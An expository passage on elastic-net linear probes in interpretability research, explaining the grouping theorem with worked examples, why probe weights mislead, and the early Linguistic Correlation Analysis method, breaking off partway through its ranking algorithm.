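# Elastic-net linear probes for selecting groups of correlated neurons

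## Neurons, linear probes and the problem of correlated features

An elastic-net linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network, usually a language model, to find out which of its neurons carry a given piece of information. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. The elastic net is a penalty on those weights that statisticians designed for data in which many measurements rise and fall together. Researchers hope it will select a short list of neurons while keeping correlated ones together, whereas an older penalty, the lasso, tends to keep one and drop its near-copies. It is harder to determine whether the selected neurons also form a group in any deeper sense.

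### A probe for verbs

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, and each layer of the model changes that list. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In BERT-base, a widely studied language model that Google released in 2018, a hidden state has 768 numbers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one of BERT's layers registers that a word is a verb. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the 768 activations for every word, and labels each word y = 1 if it is a verb and y = 0 if it is not. A logistic regression then turns the activations h into a probability p:

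s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the offset b that make the average logistic loss small. For a single word the loss is

−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

In a simplified example, a probe classifies "run" in "they run daily" using only two neurons with nonzero weights. Their activations are 1.5 and −0.5, their weights are 2 and 1, and b = −0.5. The score s is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the label were "not a verb", the same prediction would give a loss of about 2.13. Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, training pushes the weights towards values that separate the two classes.

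Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" for such a classifier in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a probe leaves the network's own weights unchanged, and the fitting problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima. Alain and Bengio used probes to study whole layers, which does not depend on any single probe weight. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they tested.

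### What counts as a neuron

In the verb example a neuron is one of the 768 hidden-state coordinates. That is the broad usage, which Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of the field, extend to a single dimension of the output of any network component. Other researchers mean something narrower. Each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind BERT and nearly all current language models) contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number separately through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. For Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of that block, just after the nonlinearity:

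a = σ(W γ(h) + c)

Here γ is a normalising step, σ is the nonlinearity, and W and c are learned. BERT-base has 3,072 feed-forward units and 768 hidden-state coordinates per layer.

The difference affects what a list of selected neurons can mean. In principle, one could rotate the axes of the hidden state, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get much the same network with different "neurons". Feed-forward units can't be rotated this way because the block's nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which is why Gurnee and colleagues expect these units to have individual meanings more often. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports them, reporting that circuits (the subsets of a model's parts that account for a behaviour) are about 100 times smaller when their parts are feed-forward activations than when they are the block's outputs. But hidden-state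 coordinates are not arbitrary either. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single coordinates across 12 pairs of language models and found an average correlation of 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, though it appeared in all 12 pairs, and the models' own axes fell well short of the best rotation available.

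Rotating the weight vector leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged but can change the sum of absolute weights. Sparse probes, like any method that seeks many exact zeros, therefore assume that the individual axes are meaningful. This assumption seems safer for feed-forward units than for hidden-state coordinates.

### Why a large weight need not mean an important neuron

To identify "verb neurons", researchers can train a linear probe to predict verbs and then sort the neurons by the size of their weights. Sajjad and colleagues describe using weights as importance scores in this way as standard practice. One easily fixed problem is that the weights depend on the scale of the activations. A neuron whose activations range over hundreds needs a far smaller weight to have the same effect as one that stays between −1 and 1, so researchers usually rescale every neuron to the same mean and variance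 first.

Correlation is a worse problem, and rescaling doesn't fix it. Suppose the earlier neuron, with activation 1.5 and weight 2, has an exact copy. The pair contributes 3 to the score with weights of 2 and 0, but also with 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. These probes make identical predictions on every word, but the copy ranks as worthless with the first pair of weights, tied with the original with the second, and top with the third. Real neurons are rarely exact copies. With near-copies, one split gives a slightly lower loss than the others, but a different sample of sentences can change which split that is. The problem can also occur without such pairs. If there are more neurons than training words, there is always some way to change the weights that leaves every training prediction unchanged.

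A neuron can also get a large weight while carrying no information about the property on its own. If neuron A is a verb signal plus some noise, and neuron B is the same noise alone, the best probe subtracts B from A. B then gets a weight as large as A's, with the opposite sign, even though B by itself is useless for finding verbs. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes this effect in brain imaging, where a decoder can give a large weight to an uninformative point in the brain because doing so cancels noise that point shares with informative ones.

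A probe can perform well by the usual measure even when its weights are a poor guide to where the two classes differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted 150 probes that were good by that measure to two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared each probe's weight vector with its activation pattern, a vector that describes how the hidden states vary with the probe's output. The pattern almost coincided with the difference between the two class averages. The median cosine between weights and pattern was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The weights were also less repeatable than the patterns. Across five refits on overlapping data, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, against 0.99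 for the patterns.

Whole sets of neurons can be interchangeable too. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on feed-forward neurons to detect false answers to medical questions. In BioMistral-7B, a probe on 500 randomly chosen neurons reached an AUROC of 0.807 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.769 for a probe on the whole layer. Careful selection beat random choice mainly when probes used fewer than about 50 neurons. Even if a list of 300 "hallucination neurons" from such a layer predicts very well, many other lists might too.

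### Three penalties

When the data leave the weights this loose, something else has to settle them, and in practice that is the penalty. The fit then minimises the average logistic loss plus one of three costs:

- L1 penalty, or lasso: λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ|
- L2 penalty, or ridge: λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²
- elastic net: λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The researcher sets the strengths λ₁ and λ₂, often by checking how well the probe predicts held-out data. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, so it penalizes large weights disproportionately. It shrinks all the weights without setting any to exactly zero.

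When two near-duplicate neurons both help to predict verbs, the lasso tends to put the weight on one and set the other to zero, and which one it keeps is close to arbitrary. Ridge keeps both, with similar weights. Waldmann, Mészáros and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies*, note that under ridge, k identical predictors each receive 1/k of the weight that one alone would get. But ridge also keeps the other 766 neurons. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed adding the two penalties to get zeros for irrelevant predictors and similar weights for correlated ones, so that near-duplicates tend to enter or leave the model together. They named this the grouping effect and proved a bound on how far two such weights can differ.

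The motivating case for the elastic net was genetics, where genes on the same biological pathway often have correlated activity. A geneticist would rather see the whole pathway than one arbitrary gene from it. Applying the method to language models carries over the assumption that neurons which vary together belong in the same group.

Software often writes the elastic net with one overall strength λ and a mixing weight α:

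λ Σⱼ [ α|wⱼ| + ½(1 − α)wⱼ² ]

In this form, α = 1 is the lasso and α = 0 is ridge (Zou and Hastie define α the other way round). Waldmann and colleagues simulated 50,000 genetic markers, 25 of which had real effects. Under a strict tuning rule, the lasso made no false selections but found too few of the real markers. The elastic net struck the best balance near α = 0.1, close to ridge, but that setting did not give the lowest prediction error. A researcher who tunes a probe only for accuracy may therefore lose some of the grouping that was the reason for choosing an elastic net.

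According to Sajjad and colleagues, L1 finds a few specialised neurons, L2 finds groups, and the elastic net accommodates both. This was the reason for using the elastic net in Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the 2019 method that ranks neurons by the weights of an elastic-net probe. Their account is a fair summary of what the penalties do to weights, but it goes too far as a claim about what is inside the network, since the same activations will yield a single specialised neuron under one penalty and a group under another.

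### Readable is not the same as used

Whatever the penalty, a probe that can read a property from the activations does not show that the model uses that property to produce its output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two older responses to this problem. One is the control task, which gives words random labels to check how much of a probe's success comes from memorising word identity. The other is to delete the direction a probe has found and see whether the model gets worse.

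Deletion of this sort is a form of ablation. For neurons, ablation means setting the chosen activations to zero (or, in a common variant, to their average) and measuring what changes. Zeroing neurons in the probe's input tests how much the probe depends on them. Testing how much the model depends on them requires zeroing them while the model runs, so that later layers receive the altered values.

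In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a clear example of the difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On harder versions of the task, a probe could read the nesting depth from the hidden state with a correlation of 0.67, yet deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for a random link. Further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the attention goes, so the model does seem to make some use of depth. These are toy models, but they show that a probe's success can be a poor guide to use even when the experimenter knows exactly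 what the task requires. A successful probe on a large language model is therefore not enough to show that the model uses what the probe reads.

### Four tests of a coherent group

"These neurons form a group" can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

The first is correlated activations. Across many words, the neurons' activations rise and fall together more than those of other neurons in the same layer. This is the property the elastic net responds to.

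If researchers refit the probe on different samples, it should select the same neurons together each time. They usually measure this repeated joint selection with Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Counting how often each neuron appears is not enough, because under the lasso two near-duplicates might each appear in half of the refits but never in the same one.

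The neurons should also share a function, meaning that they respond to the same describable thing, preferably on text other than the probe's training data. Selection by a verb probe does not establish this, as the noise-cancelling neuron shows.

The last is a joint causal effect. Ablating the set in the running model should change the relevant behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size, and the effect should come from the set as a whole, not from one powerful member. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding groups this way from scratch would mean trying every combination of neurons, which is computationally infeasible. Probes are attractive partly because they supply a list of candidates with little computation.

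These tests can disagree. Suppose two neurons are near-copies, both active on verbs, and an elastic-net probe always selects them together. If later layers get the same information from elsewhere, zeroing both neurons in the running model has no effect, so the pair passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. Suppose instead that one neuron is active on past-tense verbs and another on "-ing" forms. They fail the first test because they are never active on the same word, but removing both might badly impair the model's grammar even though removing only one does little. The elastic net does not particularly favor selecting this second pair together.

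In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used an L1 probe to find the hidden-state coordinates in BERT that separate human from machine-written text. For each of six text generators, between 45 and 62 of the 9,216 coordinates reappeared in at least 12 of 15 fits. Average Jaccard overlap between fits was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets, which is strong evidence that the selection is repeatable. But when they replaced the selected coordinates with their averages in the input of a second probe that read all 9,216, accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators. Copying in values from machine-written text instead made that probe relabel human text 10 to 16 times as often as the same swap on random coordinates did. Together, these results show that the selected coordinates carry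 the signal and that many others do too. Both interventions changed only the second probe's input. BERT never ran on the edited values, so whether BERT itself uses those neurons jointly remains untested.

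## How the elastic net gives correlated features similar weights

Zou and Hastie proved their grouping result for ordinary regression, where the target is a number and the loss is squared error. The proof is short and carries over to logistic probes with small changes. The result holds for any kind of feature, so a "neuron" can be either a hidden-state coordinate or a feed-forward unit until the discussion of rotation below.

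Write xⱼ for feature j's values over all n training examples, and y for the targets. Zou and Hastie shift everything to have mean zero and scale each xⱼ so that its squared values sum to 1. The dot product of two features is then their correlation, ρ. The fitted weights minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where Xw is the list of predictions and ‖·‖ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares.

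### Exact copies

Lemma 2 of the paper shows why the elastic net gives two identical features equal weights. Suppose a fit gives them weights of 3 and 1. Replacing both weights with their average, 2, doesn't change any prediction, because the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. But the sum of their squares drops from 10 to 8. So 3 and 1 can't be the best weights, and neither can any other unequal pair. The argument works for every penalty that treats all features alike and is strictly convex, meaning that the penalty at the midpoint between two different sets of weights is always lower than the average of the penalties at those two sets. The elastic net penalty meets both conditions when λ₂ is above zero.

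The lasso doesn't guarantee equal weights for two identical features. If their weights sum to 4, the L1 penalty is 4 whether the weights are 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. The penalty only rules out opposite signs (5 and −1 would give 6). Every same-sign split is an equally good solution, and which one the researcher sees depends on the fitting algorithm.

Splitting the weight evenly across near-copies of a feature reduces noise when their noise is independent. *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, a set of lecture slides by Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), gives the example of three noisy readings of the same quantity, each with a noise variance of 1. Their average has a noise variance of only 1/3. A model that keeps just one of the readings loses this benefit.

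### Near-copies

For features that are only similar, the result that matters is Theorem 1. If two features both have nonzero weights of the same sign, then

|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ (‖y‖ / λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ))

(The published statement measures y by the sum of its absolute values, but the proof uses its length. The length is never the larger of the two, so the version above is the stronger one.)

The proof starts from the fact that, at the minimum, the slope of the total cost with respect to each nonzero weight is zero. Writing r = y − Xw for the residuals, the errors that remain after fitting, this gives one equation per feature:

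−2 xᵢ·r + λ₁ sign(wᵢ) + 2λ₂wᵢ = 0

−2 xⱼ·r + λ₁ sign(wⱼ) + 2λ₂wⱼ = 0

Now subtract one from the other. The signs are equal, so the λ₁ terms cancel:

wᵢ − wⱼ = (1/λ₂) (xᵢ − xⱼ)·r

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so we only need to bound ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖r‖. Both features have length 1, so ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ). And ‖r‖ can't exceed ‖y‖, because the objective equals ‖y‖² when every weight is zero, and the fitted weights can't give a larger value. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

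The line before the bound is more informative than the bound, because it shows that the gap between two weights equals the difference in how well the two features match the remaining errors, divided by λ₂. The L1 penalty no longer appears in this line, so the grouping comes entirely from the L2 penalty.

The bound tightens slowly as the correlation rises, because of the square root. With ‖y‖ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the two weights can differ by at most 2 at ρ = 0.5, 0.63 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.28 at ρ = 0.99.

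### The logistic version

The same steps work for the verb probe's average logistic loss, with each neuron rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. For one word, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the score is p − y, so the condition for a nonzero weight is

−(1/n) Σₖ xₖⱼ (yₖ − pₖ) + λ₁ sign(wⱼ) + 2λ₂wⱼ = 0

where k runs over the training words. Subtracting the equations for two neurons with the same sign gives

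wᵢ − wⱼ = (1/2λ₂) · (1/n) Σₖ (xₖᵢ − xₖⱼ)(yₖ − pₖ)

With unit variances, the mean squared difference between the two neurons' activations is again 2(1 − ρ). If R is the root-mean-square residual, the typical size of y − p, then

|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ (R / 2λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ))

A probe that always outputs 0.5 has R = 0.5, and one that has learned something usually has a lower R. With R = 0.3 and ρ = 0.95, the two weights can differ by at most 0.047 when λ₂ = 1. Reducing λ₂ to 0.01 raises this limit to 4.7, which hardly constrains the weights.

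How strongly the elastic net evens out the weights depends on λ₂, and the meaning of λ₂ depends on whether the software sums or averages the loss over the n training words. If it sums the loss, λ₂ has to be n times larger to have the same effect. With 10,000 words, a λ₂ of 1 with a summed loss is equivalent to a λ₂ of 0.0001 with an averaged one. The paper sums the squared loss but scales features to length 1, so its λ₂ matches the averaged convention. For an averaged squared loss and unit-variance features, Kempe and Rosenberg give the same bound as the paper, with the root-mean-square size of y in place of its length.

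### Two neurons, worked through

Suppose a layer has two neurons with a correlation of 0.95. Their correlations with the target are 0.80 and 0.75, y has length 1, and λ₁ = 0.2. With squared loss, when both weights are positive they solve

(1 + λ₂)w₁ + 0.95w₂ = 0.80 − 0.1

0.95w₁ + (1 + λ₂)w₂ = 0.75 − 0.1

where 0.1 is half of λ₁. Under the lasso (λ₂ = 0), neuron 1 gets 0.70 and neuron 2 gets nothing. Once neuron 1 is in the model, neuron 2's match with the remaining errors is 0.75 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.085, and it would need more than 0.1 to enter. Adding the L2 penalty changes this:

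| λ₂ | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lasso) | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.686 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.496 | 0.163 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.321 | 0.230 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.90 |

The second neuron enters only when λ₂ exceeds about 0.023. Below that, the elastic net selects the same neurons as the lasso, even though the two neurons are very highly correlated. If they were exact copies, any positive λ₂ would be enough to select both. Because they differ slightly, the penalty first has to shrink neuron 1's weight until giving neuron 2 a nonzero weight lowers the objective.

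The ratio column is more informative than the difference between the weights, because a large λ₂ shrinks all the weights towards zero and so brings them close together. Part of what Theorem 1 guarantees at high λ₂ is trivial for this reason. The theorem's bound is also quite loose here, since the actual difference at λ₂ = 0.5 is 0.091 and the bound is 0.63.

The example also shows why the grouping effect should make selection more repeatable. If a new sample of sentences swapped the two neurons' correlations with the target, the lasso would move its weight of 0.70 from neuron 1 to neuron 2. The elastic net at λ₂ = 0.5 would change each weight by only 0.09 and still select both neurons.

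Zou and Hastie show that, apart from an overall scaling factor, the elastic net is equivalent to a lasso in which every correlation between features is divided by 1 + λ₂. At λ₂ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.95 between two neurons becomes 0.63, so the lasso is less likely to drop one of them as redundant. As λ₂ grows without limit, these correlations approach zero, and each feature's weight comes to depend only on its own correlation with the target, minus a threshold.

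With a very strong L2 penalty, the elastic net scores each neuron separately, without using the relations between neurons. Near-copies enter together because they have similar correlations with the label, not because the penalty identifies them as a group, so the word "grouping" is slightly misleading. This limit can matter in practice. On Zou and Hastie's prostate cancer data, which had eight clinical measurements, cross-validation chose λ₂ = 1000, where the fit was indistinguishable from scoring each measurement separately. The elastic net was also the most accurate of the five methods they compared.

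### The original experiments

The paper's simplest illustration has two hidden factors, Z₁ and Z₂. The target is Z₁ + 0.1Z₂ plus noise, so nearly all of it comes from Z₁. The fitting method doesn't see the factors, only six measurements of them: three noisy readings of Z₁ and three of Z₂, with one reading in each trio flipped in sign. Correlations within a trio are almost 1 in size, and correlations between the trios are almost 0. With 100 examples, the lasso's weights were unstable as the penalty varied and gave no hint that the measurements came in trios. With λ₂ = 0.5, the elastic net's weights changed smoothly, and the three readings of Z₁ stood out together from the three readings of Z₂. (A flipped reading gets a weight of the opposite sign. The theorem covers this case once one flips the reading back.)

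A larger simulation had 40 features. Fifteen of them mattered, in three groups of five near-copies, and the other 25 were noise. Zou and Hastie generated 50 data sets, each with 50 training examples and 50 more for choosing the penalties. The lasso kept a median of 11 features and the elastic net 16. The median squared error on test data was 46.6 for the lasso, 34.5 for the elastic net and 64.5 for ridge, which keeps every feature. Zou and Hastie compare the elastic net's behaviour here to that of an oracle. Its median of 16 is close to the true 15, but the paper doesn't report how many of the kept features were real. The elastic net also kept more features than the lasso in all four of the paper's simulations, including one where only three of eight features mattered. There the lasso kept a median of five and the elastic net six, so the elastic net's extra selections aren't always the missing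 members of a true group.

The error of 34.5 was achieved only after a correction to the fitted weights. Zou and Hastie found that the two penalties together shrink the weights too much, so they multiplied every weight by 1 + λ₂. The uncorrected version, which they call the "naïve" elastic net, had an error of 45.9 in the 40-feature simulation, barely better than the lasso. On the prostate data, tuning reduced the naïve version to ridge regression, so it kept all eight measurements.

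A probe that minimises the logistic loss plus the two penalties, without rescaling the weights afterwards, is a naïve elastic net. For fixed λ₁ and λ₂, rescaling doesn't affect which neurons are selected, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes neither their order nor which of them are zero. But rescaling does change which λ₁ and λ₂ predict best, so it can change which neurons a tuned probe selects. The accuracy gains in Zou and Hastie's paper are therefore not good evidence about these probes, but the grouping theorem applies to them directly because Zou and Hastie proved it for the naïve form.

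They also tested the elastic net on real data from 72 leukaemia patients, each with one of two types of the disease and measurements for 7,129 genes. Trained on 38 of the patients, the elastic net selected 45 genes and classified all 34 test patients correctly. The lasso could have selected at most 38 genes, because it can't give nonzero weights to more features than there are training examples. The L2 penalty removes this limit by acting like extra rows of data, one for each feature. Most probes are trained on many more labelled words than there are neurons, so the limit rarely matters for them, but it could when a researcher pools the neurons of every layer and has only a few hundred labels.

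Many of the 45 genes were probably redundant for prediction, since a rival method using 26 genes made one mistake on the test patients. This redundancy would be expected if near-copies entered the model together. But the paper doesn't check whether the 45 genes belong to shared biological pathways, which was the reason for wanting grouped selection.

### Similar weights do not guarantee joint entry

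Theorem 1 assumes that both weights are nonzero and have the same sign. Zhou (2013) proved in *On grouping effect of elastic net* that the same bound holds when the signs differ. In slides for a talk on their method, Zou and Hastie state a bound for classification losses that covers every pair of features, including pairs where one weight is zero. The last step on the slide drops a factor of √n, so the final bound is too tight for a summed loss. Such a bound exists because, as in the averaging argument behind Lemma 2, moving two weights towards each other never increases the L1 penalty.

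None of these versions implies that a group enters as a whole. In the example above, at λ₂ = 0.02, the weights are 0.686 and 0 and the bound is 15.8, so the theorem allows the second neuron to be dropped. The all-pairs version does guarantee that if one neuron's weight is larger than the bound, its partner's weight isn't zero. This applies at λ₂ = 5, where a weight of 0.102 exceeds the bound of 0.063. It doesn't apply at λ₂ = 0.5, though the second neuron still enters.

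The converse of the theorem does not hold: neurons with similar weights may be uncorrelated, so their correlations have to be measured separately. For example, two uncorrelated neurons that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target get equal weights of 0.33 when λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5.

The elastic net can select correlated neurons together even when they have different functions. If neuron A in the earlier noise-cancelling pair is instead equal parts verb signal and noise, its correlation with B, which is the noise alone, is 0.71. With the same two penalties, A gets a weight of 0.48 and B gets −0.16. The lasso would give 1.07 and −0.66, so the L2 part has reduced B's role, but B is still selected. Nothing in the mathematics refers to what a neuron responds to or how the rest of the network uses it.

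### Changing the scale of the neurons

Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations. Kempe and Rosenberg point out that if one feature is exactly twice another, the L1 penalty puts all the weight on the larger one, because it needs only half the weight for the same effect. The L2 penalty splits the weight between them in proportion to their scale. The usual step of standardising the features, which gives them all the same mean and variance, avoids this.

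Standardising is only one way to scale features, however, and the choice can change which features the lasso selects. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to real data sets twice, once after standardising and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. In data on triazines, a family of chemical compounds, the five features with the largest weights in the standardised fit all had zero weight in the other.

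Larsson and Wallin's theory covers features that are either on or off. If a feature is on in a share q of the examples, its variance is q(1 − q). After standardising, the quantity compared with the L1 threshold is proportional to the feature's true effect times √(q(1 − q)). This factor is 0.5 for a feature that is on half the time and about 0.1 for one that is on 1% of the time, so the rare feature needs an effect about five times as large to keep a nonzero weight. Dividing by the variance would fix this for the lasso, and dividing by the standard deviation would fix the corresponding problem for ridge, but no single scaling of this kind fixes both. For the elastic net, they recommend giving each feature its own penalty strength instead.

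The theory assumes uncorrelated features, although the simulations suggest that correlation makes little difference to this bias. Neuron activations also aren't binary, but a neuron that stays near zero on most words and responds strongly to a few closely resembles a rare binary feature. Two such neurons can be highly correlated only if they respond to mostly the same words, so the bias would tend to count against whole groups of rarely active neurons rather than single members.

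### Rotating the coordinates

Replacing the two neurons from the worked example with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information. Ridge would make the same predictions after this rotation, but the elastic net would not, because of its L1 penalty.

The new coordinates are uncorrelated. The sum has a covariance of (0.80 + 0.75)/√2 = 1.10 with the target, and the difference has a covariance of 0.035, well below the threshold of 0.1. With λ₂ = 0.5, the sum gets a weight of 0.41 and the difference gets zero. The probe now selects one coordinate instead of two correlated neurons, although the data and penalties are the same. If the researcher standardises the new coordinates, as most would, the difference is selected again, with a weight of 0.04 compared with 0.46 for the sum.

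Whether neurons form a correlated group thus depends partly on the choice of axes, which is a more serious problem for hidden-state coordinates than for feed-forward units. An elastic-net probe on hidden states can correctly group coordinates 14 and 203 even if they are correlated only because one feature happens to lie between those two axes.

### When the elastic net selects the right features

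Grouping correlated features is a different goal from selecting exactly the features that matter. According to Ahsen and Vidyasagar (2014), in *SGL and CLOT Algorithms Exhibit Both Near-Ideal Behavior and Grouping Effect*, the elastic net has the grouping effect, which the lasso lacks, but not the lasso's near-ideal recovery of sparse weights.

For the lasso, a known condition settles whether it can find the right set as the data grow. Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021), in *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, set it out together with its elastic-net counterpart. Let C be the correlation matrix of the features that matter, s the signs of their true weights w, and c the correlations of one irrelevant feature with them. In Zou and Hastie's scaling, the lasso needs

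|cᵀ C⁻¹ s| < 1

for every irrelevant feature, by some fixed margin, and the elastic net needs

|cᵀ (C + λ₂I)⁻¹ (s + (2λ₂/λ₁) w)| < 1

Roughly, no irrelevant feature may resemble the relevant ones too closely when one adds up its resemblance to all of them.

For example, suppose neurons A and B are uncorrelated and each contributes to the target with weight b. Neuron C has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but adds nothing once both are in the model. The lasso's condition fails because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the lasso will select C. For the elastic net, the left-hand side becomes 1.2(1 + 2λ₂b/λ₁)/(1 + λ₂), which can be below 1 only if λ₁ is greater than 2.4b. But any λ₁ of 2b or more sets the weights of A and B to zero, so no combination of the two penalties selects A and B alone.

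This fits the pattern Jia and Yu (2010) reported in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p ≫ n*. They identified cases where the elastic net can find the true features and the lasso can't, but pointed out through examples that when the lasso fails, the elastic net very likely does too. Their guarantees require the number of training examples to grow faster than q log(p − q), where q is the number of features that matter and p is the total number of features.

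Zhu and colleagues simulated a harder case with 200 to 600 features. Relevant features had correlations of 0.3 with one another and 0.5 with the irrelevant ones. Both conditions failed in every setting they considered. Even when the penalty strengths were chosen using the true answer, the elastic net selected irrelevant features along with all the relevant ones. Their method, which builds the correlation matrix into the penalty, selected fewer irrelevant features. Zou and Zhang (2009) had earlier proposed a modified elastic net in *On the Adaptive Elastic-Net with a Diverging Number of Parameters*, with an explicit aim of selecting correctly among correlated features.

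This failure is a problem for a neuron probe because false members of a group are hard to tell from true ones. A neuron that correlates with several useful neurons but adds no information to them will tend to be selected, and the correlation test won't rule it out. The theory also assumes that the labels depend on a true set of relevant features. Since all 768 coordinates carry a little information about verbs, it isn't clear that such a set exists.

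### Similar accuracy, different selections

In an early test of the elastic net on neural data, Carroll, Cecchi and colleagues (2008, *Prediction and interpretation of distributed neural activity with sparse models*) used brain scans of three people playing a virtual-reality game. Each scan recorded activity in 33,000 to 35,000 small volumes of brain called voxels. The researchers used this activity to predict 24 ratings of what was happening in the game, such as whether instructions were playing. For each rating, they fitted one model to each of two sessions, tested it on the other session, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the voxels the two models selected.

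Raising λ₂ from 0.1 to 2.0 barely affected accuracy, but it usually increased the overlap between sessions and often increased the number of voxels selected. Larger selections overlap more by chance, though that accounts for very little here, since two random sets of 300 voxels out of 34,000 would overlap by about 0.4%. The result therefore supports the argument from the two-neuron example that sharing weight among near-copies makes a selection less dependent on the sample.

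The overlap was still poor, averaging no more than 17% for any of the 24 ratings at any λ₂. Carroll and colleagues attributed this partly to the ratings, some of which were too broad or too specific to map neatly onto brain function. Redundancy probably contributed too, since models built on randomly chosen voxels predicted about as well as those built on carefully chosen ones, much as random neurons did in BioMistral.

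The two settings also produced maps that differed in which brain areas they included, as well as in how sparse they were. For the "instructions" rating in one participant, λ₂ = 2.0 gave a fairly small number of extended clusters, the most prominent of them in areas involved in language, which makes sense for spoken instructions. With λ₂ = 0.1 the map was spottier and included a cluster, missing from the other map, in an area usually associated with working memory. Both models predicted the rating almost equally well, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between the maps. Carroll and colleagues could at least compare the clusters with what neuroscientists already knew about those regions, which isn't possible for the coordinates of a hidden state because they have no anatomy.

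## The first elastic-net neuron probes: translation and language models, 2019

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2019. They chose the elastic net hoping to find both specialised neurons and groups of neurons. Their experiments show that the method ranks informative neurons above less informative ones. There is little evidence in the paper that it finds groups, and the L2 penalty they used was far too weak to guarantee that it would.

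### The networks and the labels

Dalvi and colleagues studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, updating its hidden state as it goes. Some were translation models for English, French and German, and others were language models, which predict the next word. In the translation models, the probes used only the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. It had two layers, each with 500 neurons in each of two reading directions, for a total of 2,000.

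A neuron in this work is therefore a coordinate of the hidden state. But an LSTM computes each coordinate with its own gates and nonlinearity, so the earlier concern about rotating the axes doesn't apply.

The probes predicted each word's part of speech, morphology (such as tense and number), and semantic type (such as location or month). Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech and morphology labels for 20,000 training sentences and 4,000 test sentences.

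On English parts of speech, the probe was right for 93.5% of words with the translation encoder and 92.9% with the language model. A lookup that gives every word its most frequent tag scores nearly as high, at 91.6%. A probe could therefore get most of its accuracy by recognising common words, and some of the neurons with large weights may identify words rather than grammar. On semantic tags, the lookup scores only 84.2%, which leaves more room for the network to contribute, and the probe scored 90.1% with the translation encoder. In French, two of the four probes did worse than the lookup.

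### From weights to a ranking

The LCA probe predicts all the tags at once, so each neuron has a separate weight for each tag. The loss is

−Σₖ ln P(tagₖ | hₖ) + λ₁ Σ |w| + λ₂ Σ w²

where k runs over the training words and the penalties cover every weight for every tag. Once the probe is trained, an algorithm turns the weights into a single ranking of neurons:

1. For each tag, add up the absolute weights of all the neurons. This total is the tag's weight mass.
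2. Choose a small percentage p. For each tag, take the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they make up p% of its weight mass.
3. Pool the neurons taken for all the tags, and add any new ones to the end of the ranking.
4. Raise p a little and repeat, until p reaches 100%.

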